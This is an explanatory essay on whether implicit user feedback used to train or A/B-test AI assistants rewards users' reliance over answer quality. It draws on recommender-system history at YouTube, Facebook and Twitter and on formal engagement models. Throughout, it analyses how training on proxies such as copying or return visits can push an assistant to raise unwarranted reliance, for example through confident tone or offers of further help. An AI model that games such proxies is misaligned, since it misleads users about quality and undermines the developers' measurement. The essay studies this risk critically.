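# Does implicit feedback from AI assistant users reward reliance over quality?

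## What is implicit feedback, and what would it mean for it to reward reliance?

Implicit feedback is user behaviour from which a developer infers the user's opinion, without asking for a rating. Search engine operators have used it since the early 2000s, when they began to treat a click on a result as a sign that the result was useful. Companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT now collect it too, and can use it to train the assistant's language model or to choose between two versions of the product. It is still unclear whether this improves the answers or mainly leads people to rely on the assistant more.

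The treasurer of a sports club asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that adds up unpaid fees by month. She presses the copy button, asks how to make the formula skip blank rows, and closes the window. The next day she comes back with another spreadsheet question. The product can record that she copied the formula, how long she took to do so, how far she scrolled, the wording of her follow-up question, the length of the session and her return. It can also record that she didn't press thumbs-up or ask for a new answer. The developer can't tell from this record whether the totals were right, because it would look the same if the formula had left out March and she hadn't noticed.

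### Implicit and explicit feedback

Researchers knew about most of these behaviours long before chatbots. In their 2003 review, *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, Kelly and Teevan described implicit feedback techniques as watching people's natural interactions with a system. They sorted the behaviours by purpose: examining an item, keeping it, referring to it, annotating it or creating something of one's own. Their table lists copying and pasting as a way of referring. It also includes ratings, but they set these aside as explicit feedback, which is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer.

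Writers on AI assistants distinguish implicit from explicit feedback less consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the heart emoji that a user can attach to a chatbot's reply as an implicit signal. But a user who picks a heart is judging the reply, whatever she thinks the company will do with it, so the heart is explicit in form. The paper also mentions continuing the conversation and returning the next day as possible signals, and these are fully implicit. The distinction matters because the two kinds of signal can mislead in different ways. A user may give a heart for a warm tone rather than a correct answer, and may return the next day for reasons unrelated to the previous day's answer.

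What people type falls somewhere between explicit and implicit feedback. A user who writes "no, that column is text" wants a working formula and isn't trying to rate anything, but the message still shows that the user found the answer wrong. Microsoft treats such messages as a new category of feedback in an account of how it learns from conversations with the web version of its Copilot assistant. It describes a method for scoring them called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics), which uses three successive prompts to a large language model. The first extracts the passages in which users showed satisfaction or annoyance. The second condenses these into a rubric of recurring patterns, such as praise for an answer or a sudden change of subject after a mistake. The third applies the rubric to a new conversation and rates how satisfied the user was.

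Microsoft tested the method on anonymised conversations in which the user had also pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used a weighted F1 score, a measure of agreement that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. SPUR scored 77.4 and GPT-4 without the rubric scored 74.1, so the rubric added little. Open-source reward models, which score answers according to other people's preferences, scored only 17.8. Microsoft suggests that those people's preferences may differ from the user's. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since coin tosses would score about 50. The way the team converted reward scores into yes-or-no verdicts probably contributed.

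A more basic limit is that SPUR was judged against users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It estimates which one a user would have pressed, and a user who is pleased with a wrong formula presses thumbs-up. When Microsoft applied SPUR more widely, estimated satisfaction generally rose with the complexity of the task, as long as the user had completed at least part of it, and was highest for finished tasks that involved creating something. Those are presumably also the tasks in which people hand over the most work. A satisfaction score can't show whether users were pleased because the result was good or because they didn't have to do the work themselves.

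### How a signal reaches the model

The established way to fit a language model to human wishes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer pays annotators to compare pairs of answers according to written guidelines, then uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which assigns each answer a score *r*. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. No person needs to read the answers at this last stage. The assistant is therefore trained on a prediction of human judgement, including any errors in that prediction.

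Annotators are expensive, and Han and colleagues argue that experts who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. Ratings from the users themselves would meet that objection, but few people give them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 1 to 3% of users. Asking more often can disrupt the conversation, as *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out. Behavioural data takes no extra effort from users and accumulates with every session. Kelly and Teevan described the same trade-off in 2003, when researchers generally thought implicit measures were less accurate than explicit ones but attractive because there was so much data. Having more data has not guaranteed better models, however. Liu and colleagues tried training on the content of users' follow-up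 messages, in addition to whether the messages were positive or negative, and found that this helped on short benchmark questions but not on longer and more complex ones.

A behavioural signal can shape an assistant in three ways. The most direct is to train a reward model to predict the behaviour, as Meta did with heart reactions. The developer labels each recorded reply 1 if the chosen behaviour followed and 0 if it did not, then trains a model to estimate the probability of that behaviour from the conversation and the reply. The developer uses this estimate as a score in reinforcement learning, often alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. If the behaviour were copying, the treasurer's formula would be labelled 1. Training would then favour whatever features tended to accompany copying across all users, whether or not they had caused it.

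A developer can also use the signal to filter training examples, so that the model learns to imitate only the answers that users took up. In a variant called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer pairs a favoured answer with a disfavoured one and trains the model to raise the probability of the first relative to the second. Data for such filtering is plentiful. GitHub, whose coding assistant is also called Copilot, announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on data from its Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The data it may collect includes outputs that the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, navigation patterns and thumbs ratings.

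GitHub does not explain how it sorts good examples from bad. It reports that earlier training on data from Microsoft employees brought improvements, but the only one it names is a higher acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that users accept. If the training gives more weight to accepted suggestions, the acceptance rate should rise whether or not the code gets better.

In the remaining route, the developer never trains on the signal. It runs an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more versions of the product, and releases the version with the better results. Each test settles only one choice, but a long series of them steadily moves the product towards whatever the tests measure. This selection affects everything that differs between versions, including tone, length and offers of further help. A company could truthfully say that it does not train on return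 visits and still use them to pick every release. Slow signals are especially likely to influence the product through A/B tests, because long-term outcomes such as whether users stay active can be much harder to predict from single replies, as Han and colleagues found. Developers can also combine the routes. Han and colleagues trained on their reaction signal, recommended its predicted rate as one of several checks before release, and measured it again in a live A/B test.

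Useful implicit feedback may extend well beyond clicks. Chang and colleagues had 59 paid crowd workers question language models about unfamiliar topics while the website logged their mouse position and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 tasks, the workers stated which of two replies they preferred. Models that had only the text predicted these preferences with about 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A classifier with the mouse and gaze data reached 64%, largely because people spend more time on a reply they like and read further into it. The team then used predicted preferences to choose DPO training pairs for eight small language models. Another language model scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and they improved by 0.12 points when the predictions came from text alone and by 0.35 when they came from a classifier with mouse data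 but no gaze data. These gains are small, and a check with human judges covered only 30 prompts on one model. The workers had also picked subjects they knew little about, so their preferences are weak evidence that the preferred answers were correct. Still, the mouse data was the more useful signal and requires no camera, and Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without consent.

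### Reliance, overreliance and dependence

All of these signals are proxies for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly. Each thing they might represent, or drift towards representing, needs its own name.

| Term | Meaning | In the treasurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | How far an answer serves the user's purpose, judged with full information and after its consequences are known | The monthly totals are right, and stay right when new members join |
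| Engagement | The amount and frequency of use | Two questions on one day, another on the next |
| Retention | The share of users who are still active after a set period | She counts towards it if she is still using the assistant two weeks later |
| Reliance | Acting on an assistant's output, or handing it a task, without doing or fully checking the work oneself | She pastes in the formula and reports the total |
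| Overreliance | Reliance that the output does not deserve, above all accepting answers that are wrong | The formula skips March and she reports the total anyway |
| Dependence | A lasting loss of the ability or willingness to manage without the assistant | A year later she can no longer repair a simple sum |

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. It notes that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Someone with a deadline, for example, may paste in a formula she half doubts. The paper also separates overreliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of substituting the machine for one's own judgement and learning. A newcomer can overrely by accepting one wrong formula without becoming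 dependent, and a veteran who tests every formula but couldn't write one is dependent without overrelying. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as risks of AI, merges the two by defining over-reliance as excessive dependence at the expense of one's own capabilities.

Reliance is often appropriate. Few people check a calculator's answers by hand, and Ibrahim and colleagues say this is of little concern because the tool is highly reliable, the skill it replaces is narrow, and an error usually does little harm. Microsoft (2024) defines appropriate reliance as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so a user who rejects a correct output has also made a mistake.

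Unchecked legal citations are the standard example of harmful reliance on AI. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark dispute in which an AI system had invented 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief. By his own account, the lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Two later filings also contained invented cases, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client. Under an engagement metric, each round of AI review would have counted in the product's favour as additional use.

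In the laboratory, researchers can measure reliance fairly precisely because they record a person's answer before showing the advice. One common measure, the weight of advice, divides how far the person moved by how far the advice was from their first answer: (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. A product log normally contains no first answer, so it can't show whether the treasurer had worked out the same formula herself and copied the assistant's version to save typing, or had no idea what the formula should be. Even in experiments, the result alone doesn't show how a person used the advice, and *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) criticises outcome-based measures because they cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive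 blind compliance".

### What the claim says

A signal rewards reliance over quality when a change that raises reliance but not quality raises the signal. Suppose a developer tests two versions of an assistant that give the treasurer the same correct formula. One also explains how to adapt it to other columns, and the other offers to write the next formula for her. Assume her purpose is only to get the fees added up, so the explanation makes no difference to how well the answer serves it. With the offer, she comes back for every new column, so messages and return visits go up while quality stays the same. A developer who chooses by messages or return visits will choose the version with the offer. This is an example of reliance optimisation, which is training or selection that raises users' reliance without a matching rise in quality, whether or not anyone intends it.

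The condition means only that the developer cannot treat a rise in the signal as a rise in quality. The same signal may also rise when answers improve, as most plausible signals do. Better answers deserve more reliance, so a rise in reliance does not by itself show that the condition is met. The additional reliance need not be harmful either, since the treasurer may have more useful things to do than learn spreadsheet syntax.

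A signal that mostly follows quality may still be unsafe to optimise. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it as an instrument of control. For example, people may well copy good answers more often than bad ones when nobody has shaped the answers to get them copied. But training that rewards copying also rewards anything else that makes people copy, such as a confident tone or a tidy box around a formula, so copying may no longer follow quality.

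How much damage this does depends on which changes are easiest to make. Let *q* be the gain in quality and *u* the gain in unwarranted reliance, meaning reliance not explained by better quality. Suppose the signal equals 3q + u, and quality is harder to improve, which we represent with a penalty of 3q² for quality and u²/2 for unwarranted reliance. Training that maximises the signal minus these penalties ends at q = 1/2 and u = 1. In these invented units, unwarranted reliance grows twice as much as quality, although it has a third of the weight in the signal. Some other penalties would reverse this result, and a developer can't tell which case applies from a strong correlation between signal and quality in past logs. To find out, the developer has to change the assistant and measure quality separately from the signal.

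## What did recommender systems learn from optimising engagement?

Social network and video companies have run experiments of this kind for more than a decade. Their recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees, mostly rank items by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, watch, like or comment. Several companies replaced the measures they were optimising after seeing what those measures encouraged. Company statements, leaked documents and outside audits record much of what happened.

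### From clicks to watch time

Early recommender systems often worked from explicit ratings. The Netflix Prize, announced in 2006, offered a million dollars for a better way to predict how many stars customers would give a film. Video sites had clicks, which were more plentiful than ratings. Until 2012 YouTube designed its suggestions to get views, so an enticing thumbnail could matter more than the video itself. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights in 2011. She clicks on one video after another, and the system counts each click as a success even though she finds only other fans talking about the match.

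In March 2012 YouTube began to rank suggested videos by watch time, and in October it announced the same change for search. The new ranking favoured videos that increased the total time a viewer spent watching in a session, including time spent on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are "happier with the content they've found". Watch time does correct a fault in clicks, since someone who leaves after five seconds probably didn't want the video. But as with GitHub's acceptance rate, viewing time should rise once a company optimises for it, so the increase doesn't show that viewers were happier.

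Video makers quickly adapted, some by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, and others by lengthening theirs to gain more minutes of viewing. YouTube warned that these tactics might backfire because it measured whole viewing sessions rather than individual videos.

By 2021 YouTube no longer treated all viewing as equally valuable, acknowledging that people sometimes stay up late watching random videos when they could have been learning a language. It now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Since most people don't answer, a model predicts their ratings, and YouTube checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data. For news and science it doesn't rely on satisfaction alone, because a viewer may be delighted with a video claiming that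 the Earth is flat. Human evaluators judge the quality of such material, and their judgements can override the other signals. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed YouTube director says*, YouTube director Beaupré describes a viewer who keeps watching for something the video never delivers, and concludes that no single metric is a good indicator of value.

The length of a test can change its result. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. The figures appear in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, most of them from seven large platforms. Facebook removed several checks on low-quality posts, such as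 clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, and on that schedule both companies would have kept the lower-quality content.

### Facebook's points for interaction

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would give more weight to interactions between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, particularly of video, was worse for people's well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports a commercial motive as well. Comments, likes and reshares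 had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared users would eventually leave.

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. A substantial comment earned its 30 points whether it congratulated the author or insulted her. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

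That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook about a post listing things white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed was struggling to find readers for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti was not a neutral observer, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had lost some of it, but political parties had similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

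By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. The evidence on whether users were better off is mixed. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment from the same year in which 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking than under the old one. Another comparison, with 100,000 respondents, found no difference in general well-being.

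The experiments are better evidence about ranking itself, because they compare users over the same period. But they would miss the change that Peretti and the Polish party described. When publishers and politicians write angrier posts, users still on the old ranking receive them too, so both groups can end up worse off with no difference between them.

Facebook repaired parts of the formula over the next three years. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report based on internal documents, traces how the company weighted emoji reactions. Facebook had valued each reaction at five likes since 2017, reasoning that an emoji takes more effort and so shows a stronger response. This may be true, but a strong response isn't always favourable. Zuckerberg had encouraged users to press the angry face when they disliked something, which brought them more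 posts of the same kind. Facebook cut all reactions to four likes in 2018. By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the angry face to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't change.

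Another fix met more resistance. The formula favoured posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares, and Facebook's staff had found that false content spread this way. In spring 2020 the company removed that boost for civic and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to remove it more widely if that meant a material loss of MSI. Facebook was now limiting improvements to the site to protect a measure it had introduced to improve people's time there.

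### A model of impulsive and reflective preferences

A platform can make these mistakes even if it only wants its users to be happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform with that aim, which can see how long people stay but not what they get out of it. They compare it to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. Some guests may be grateful, but others were hoping the host would take the bowl away.

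Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as what the user really wants. It has four variables:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
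- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs her *W* and gives her nothing. This leads to two formulas:

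Expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Suppose *v̄* is 2, *W* is 1, and the platform tries different kinds of content.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
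| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

A platform that counts only items can't distinguish the bottom two rows, even though one leaves the user with four times as much value as the other. If the platform keeps increasing *p* because engagement keeps rising, it reaches ten items at p = 5/6, where the net value to the user is zero. She quits if *p* rises any further, so engagement is highest just before she leaves.

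Return visits are a better signal in this model because the reflective self decides whether to come back. But the signal is coarse, because a user returns as long as she expects any positive value. Someone who gets 5 units of value from each session and someone who gets 0.1 both keep coming back.

Some moreishness can benefit the user. Suppose moreish content is also more enjoyable, so *v̄* equals 2 + 0.8p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where she views six items and gets a net value of 6, compared with 5 when the content isn't moreish. A platform that maximises engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where she views between 13 and 14 items and gets a net value of zero.

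Engagement can also be misleading even when no content is moreish, if the content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *q* at 0.9 and *v̄* at 1.3, the user chooses to watch ten items instead of five, and her net value falls from 5 to 3.

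Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Suppose *p* never exceeds α, *v̄* stays within β of some typical value v₀, and the user would view *T* items on average if the platform gave her the content that was best for her. Then optimising engagement reduces her net value by at most 2βT + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α). With α and β both at 0.05, v₀ at 2 and *T* at 5, this is about 0.6, against a best possible net value of about 5. Engagement is also a good guide when nothing is moreish and the content that holds people's interest for longer is worth more to them.

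A platform can't observe *p* directly, but it can ask people after a session how worthwhile it was. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. A small survey may be enough, because the platform only needs it to decide how far to trust its engagement data, not to rank every item.

The model can't represent dependence, because it assumes that users correctly predict how much they will get out of a visit and that past use doesn't change what they want later.

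### What it costs users to steer the system

A user who knows that the system infers her preferences wrongly could try to correct it by refusing what tempts her. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would require. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and her impulsive self determines how long she stays. The system optimises for engagement and uses her choices to infer what kind of user she is.

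Suppose that tempting videos keep a user watching for ten minutes on average and useful ones for four. If she accepts everything, the system gains nothing by offering her the useful ones. She has to turn down tempting videos more than 60% of the time before a useful suggestion produces more watch time on average. Each time she refuses, she misses whatever pleasure the video would have given her. The system also adapts slowly, because other users really do prefer the tempting videos and it can't at first distinguish her from them.

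Shirali proves that users can steer the system towards what they want only if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise, they end up serving the system's objective. This horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that does nothing except show disinterest. These theoretical results assume that the system knows how its users behave and responds optimally. Shirali suggests that they may also apply to chatbots, where a company that charges per call gains from a long conversation but an engineer may want one quick answer.

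Many feeds have a button for showing disinterest, but very few people press it. Most platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, a few per cent of users or fewer used such controls. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used this feedback to predict what people would dislike and ranked posts accordingly, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%. Feedback from a few people improved the feed for many others, so each user has less steering to do than they would alone.

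### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of engagement ranking with people's own preferences. The researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

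Milli and colleagues measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied. Tweets from the engagement ranking were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 SD and more hostile to political opponents by 0.24 SD. Participants liked them very slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but liked the political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. In Twitter's own long-term experiment, people on a chronological feed viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day. The ranking therefore had a large effect on how much people used Twitter and a very small one on how much they wanted the tweets it showed them. The overall rating alone would also not have revealed that the ranking did worse on politics.

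The researchers then re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had seen, using that person's stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People asked what they want to see may therefore choose a more one-sided feed. The pool of 20 tweets may exaggerate this, as it perhaps contained few civil tweets from opponents. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey, which is not how people normally read a feed.

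### The case for engagement

The best-known contrary evidence comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023. They gave some users a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the change had no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other political side). Cunningham and colleagues report that large ranking changes typically move such broad attitudes by less than 0.05 SD. The chronological feed also raised the share of material from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

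These results don't contradict the Twitter audit, in which Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt just after reading a tweet. Such feelings may fade before they affect anyone's general attitudes. The Facebook experiments compared a chronological feed with the ordinary feed, which already included checks on low-quality posts, so they didn't test pure engagement ranking. As with MSI, the experiments couldn't detect changes in what people post. Still, they make it hard to argue that engagement ranking by itself makes individual users much more polarised within a few months.

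Engagement also carries information about value. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users remained less active and less likely to stay. Participants also thought that deliberate actions, such as saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment, predicted retention better than quick ones. Cunningham and colleagues still favour adding other signals, above all surveys about particular items and scores for the quality of a post. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys, but predictions of how users will answer them are weak. On one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Several platforms said that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence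 for this.

Much of this evidence comes from platform employees describing unpublished work, and most of it concerns retention. People can stay on a platform for reasons other than value, such as habit or having friends there. When researchers measure satisfaction with a whole platform, most ranking changes are too small to have a detectable effect on it.

Companies also disagree about whether bad content is naturally engaging. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. YouTube says it has no evidence that such content is more engaging on average, and notes that flat-Earth videos get relatively few views. But YouTube limits how often it recommends those videos, so their view counts are weak evidence of how engaging they would otherwise be. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues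 (2025) argue in *Better Feeds* that Facebook's pattern isn't natural, because rankings teach people what to post and so help to produce the behaviour that companies then observe.

Moehring and colleagues, a group of recommender-system experts, want platforms to optimise for long-term value to the user rather than return to chronological feeds, which reward people for posting constantly. They also want platforms to publish the weights they give to different signals and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. Platforms would have to exempt some users from changes for at least 12 months, report the combined results and let independent auditors check them. Tests of this length would probably detect more reversals like YouTube's, which took under three months. Facebook's appeared somewhere between one month and two years, so even a year might not always be enough. The results also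 depend on what the platform measures, and a year-long test that measures only time spent wouldn't show whether users benefited.

### Claims to test on assistants

Assistants write their own answers instead of choosing among other people's posts, so these findings may not carry over. Several of them do suggest claims that a developer could check:

1. Some changes that increase use of an assistant over two weeks will reduce it over a year. To check, a developer would keep a random group of users on the old version and see how often the early and late results point in opposite directions. If they almost never do, short tests are good enough for predicting use, though they still don't measure quality.

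2. For similar tasks, satisfaction will rise with the length of a session and then fall. If it keeps rising, assistants are less moreish than feeds and session length is a safer target.

3. A version chosen for engagement will get slightly better ratings overall and worse ratings for some kinds of request. The raters shouldn't know which version wrote which answer, and the developer has to decide on the categories beforehand, since with enough categories one will look worse by chance.

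4. The effort a user puts into responding will show how strongly she reacted to an answer better than it shows whether the answer was right. Experts could check a sample of answers that drew long replies against a sample that drew a single click.

5. Developers will be able to drop the most misleading signal from a mixed score without losing users, as Facebook did with the angry face. This is the cheapest claim to test: set the signal's weight to zero for a random group, then compare both their use and the accuracy of the answers they receive.

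## How does using an assistant differ from scrolling a feed?

People usually open a feed to see what is there and an assistant to get something done. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of research by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, reports that the main uses in a random sample of ChatGPT messages were guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and looking for information (21.3%). According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which covers the same research, 56% of work messages were requests for the model to perform a task. But over 70% of all messages were unrelated to work, and the type of request doesn't show how definite the user's aim was, since someone who asks for career advice may be deciding on a job offer or just passing the time.

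A definite task makes the proxy problem milder because success can be judged by something other than time spent, but people scrolling a feed often have no such task. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user with one narrow task wants a single item, so viewing anything after it wastes her time. A developer who knew the task could treat extra messages as a warning sign.

### Sessions that end because they succeeded

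Search companies learned before assistants existed that a short visit can be a good one. They had treated a click as a success and an abandoned query, where the user neither clicks nor searches again, as a failure. But results pages had begun to show weather reports, exchange rates and phone numbers, so many people had no reason to click. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, gave the name "good abandonment" to cases where the user leaves because the results page has already met her need.

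The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from the United States, Japan and China. The logs didn't record what people wanted, so the researchers judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query. "1 USD in GBP" passed, while "free ringtones" failed because the person presumably wanted a download. Including doubtful cases, the share that passed ranged from 19% on Japanese computers to 55% on American phones. For the queries that passed, the researchers then checked the page Google had returned. On average, it clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of cases on computers and 70% on phones.

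These figures are rough because nobody asked the users. Still, a search company trying to reduce all abandonment would have treated some successful searches as failures. Good abandonment is also hard to distinguish from bad, and Khabsa, Crook and colleagues still called this a hard problem seven years later in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (2016).

Assistants put almost every answer on the page, and Chang and colleagues note that users of many of these products rarely click on anything. Successful sessions therefore often end in good abandonment, where the user leaves without clicking because they have what they need. The treasurer may close the window because she has a working formula or because she has given up, but a developer has little reason to assume that a longer session would have been better. OpenAI accepts this in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT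 for* (2025): "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked."

In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Good abandonment doesn't prevent this measure from rewarding reliance, because an offer to write the treasurer's next formula can keep every session short and still bring her back.

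### What users can check and what they can't

Users can test some of what an assistant produces, which they can't do with a video recommendation. A spreadsheet formula runs or returns an error, and a treasurer can compare its total with the bank statement. These tests reduce the risk of rewarding reliance over quality, but only for the mistakes they catch, and a formula that leaves out March still runs without an error. Writing and guidance, which together make up more than half of ChatGPT use, mostly can't be tested this way.

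Users also complain to assistants in words, which they rarely do with feeds. A complaint can get an assistant to fix a wrong formula at once, whereas pressing a feed's "Not interested" button helps later, if at all. Such complaints resemble the low-effort signals that make it easier for users to steer the algorithm in Shirali's model.

But users can only object to errors they notice, and people often ask an assistant because they can't judge the answer themselves. One of OpenAI's examples of helpful use is a person who needs to understand her lab results. Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer can't assess even after using it, such as a car repair or medical advice. Much of what an assistant provides is a credence good. A person watching videos in a feed, by contrast, can judge fairly well whether a tennis video entertained her, though not whether a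 science video was accurate.

A user's acceptance of an answer is very weak evidence of its quality if she couldn't assess the answer or didn't read it. Chang and colleagues offer some evidence that this happens. In their study, the text alone barely predicted the crowd workers' preferences. They think this is because the answers had no obvious errors to someone unfamiliar with the topic, though differences in taste might explain it equally well. Their gaze data also showed that some people barely read the response.

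### An answer written for one person

A feed's ranking only selects among posts that other people have made, whereas training an assistant can directly change every sentence it writes, including how confident it sounds and whether it ends with an offer of more help. Facebook's ranking also changed the tone of posts, but only after publishers and politicians noticed what the formula rewarded and adapted to it.

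In the invented example at the end of the first section, training ended with a gain of 1/2 in quality (q) and 1 in unwarranted reliance (u). Suppose unwarranted reliance is four times as hard to increase in a system that only chooses among finished texts, so that its penalty is 2u² instead of u²/2. Quality still rises by 1/2, but unwarranted reliance rises by only 1/4. The signal is the same in both cases, but the outcome is worse when the system can easily change its tone.

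The same freedom also helps quality, because a developer can train an assistant to make fewer mistakes, while a recommender system can't repair a bad video. Nobody can tell from the argument alone which effect is larger, though changing an assistant's tone is presumably easier than making its answers correct.

Private conversations remove another check. When someone posts a false claim on a social network, other people can see it and reply. These corrections are unreliable, and Facebook's ranking formula also rewarded the quarrels, but nobody else can correct the treasurer's formula unless she shows it to them. Outside researchers also can't collect the answers that millions of people receive in private as easily as they can collect public posts.

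Memory lets an assistant adapt to one person over months. OpenAI now sells dots, an assistant that acts without being asked. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* reports that the employee who leads the work says his own has learned his wife's preference for matcha and the kinds of playground that suit his son, and suggests a family outing every Sunday. Its suggestions may well be better than those of an assistant that knows nothing about the family. But memory also makes retention harder to interpret, because a user may stay to avoid teaching a new assistant everything again, even if a competitor's answers are better.

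Return visits are also a weaker signal when the assistant messages first, because the user no longer has to decide to come back. If it sends her a suggestion on Sunday morning and she replies, she still counts as active.

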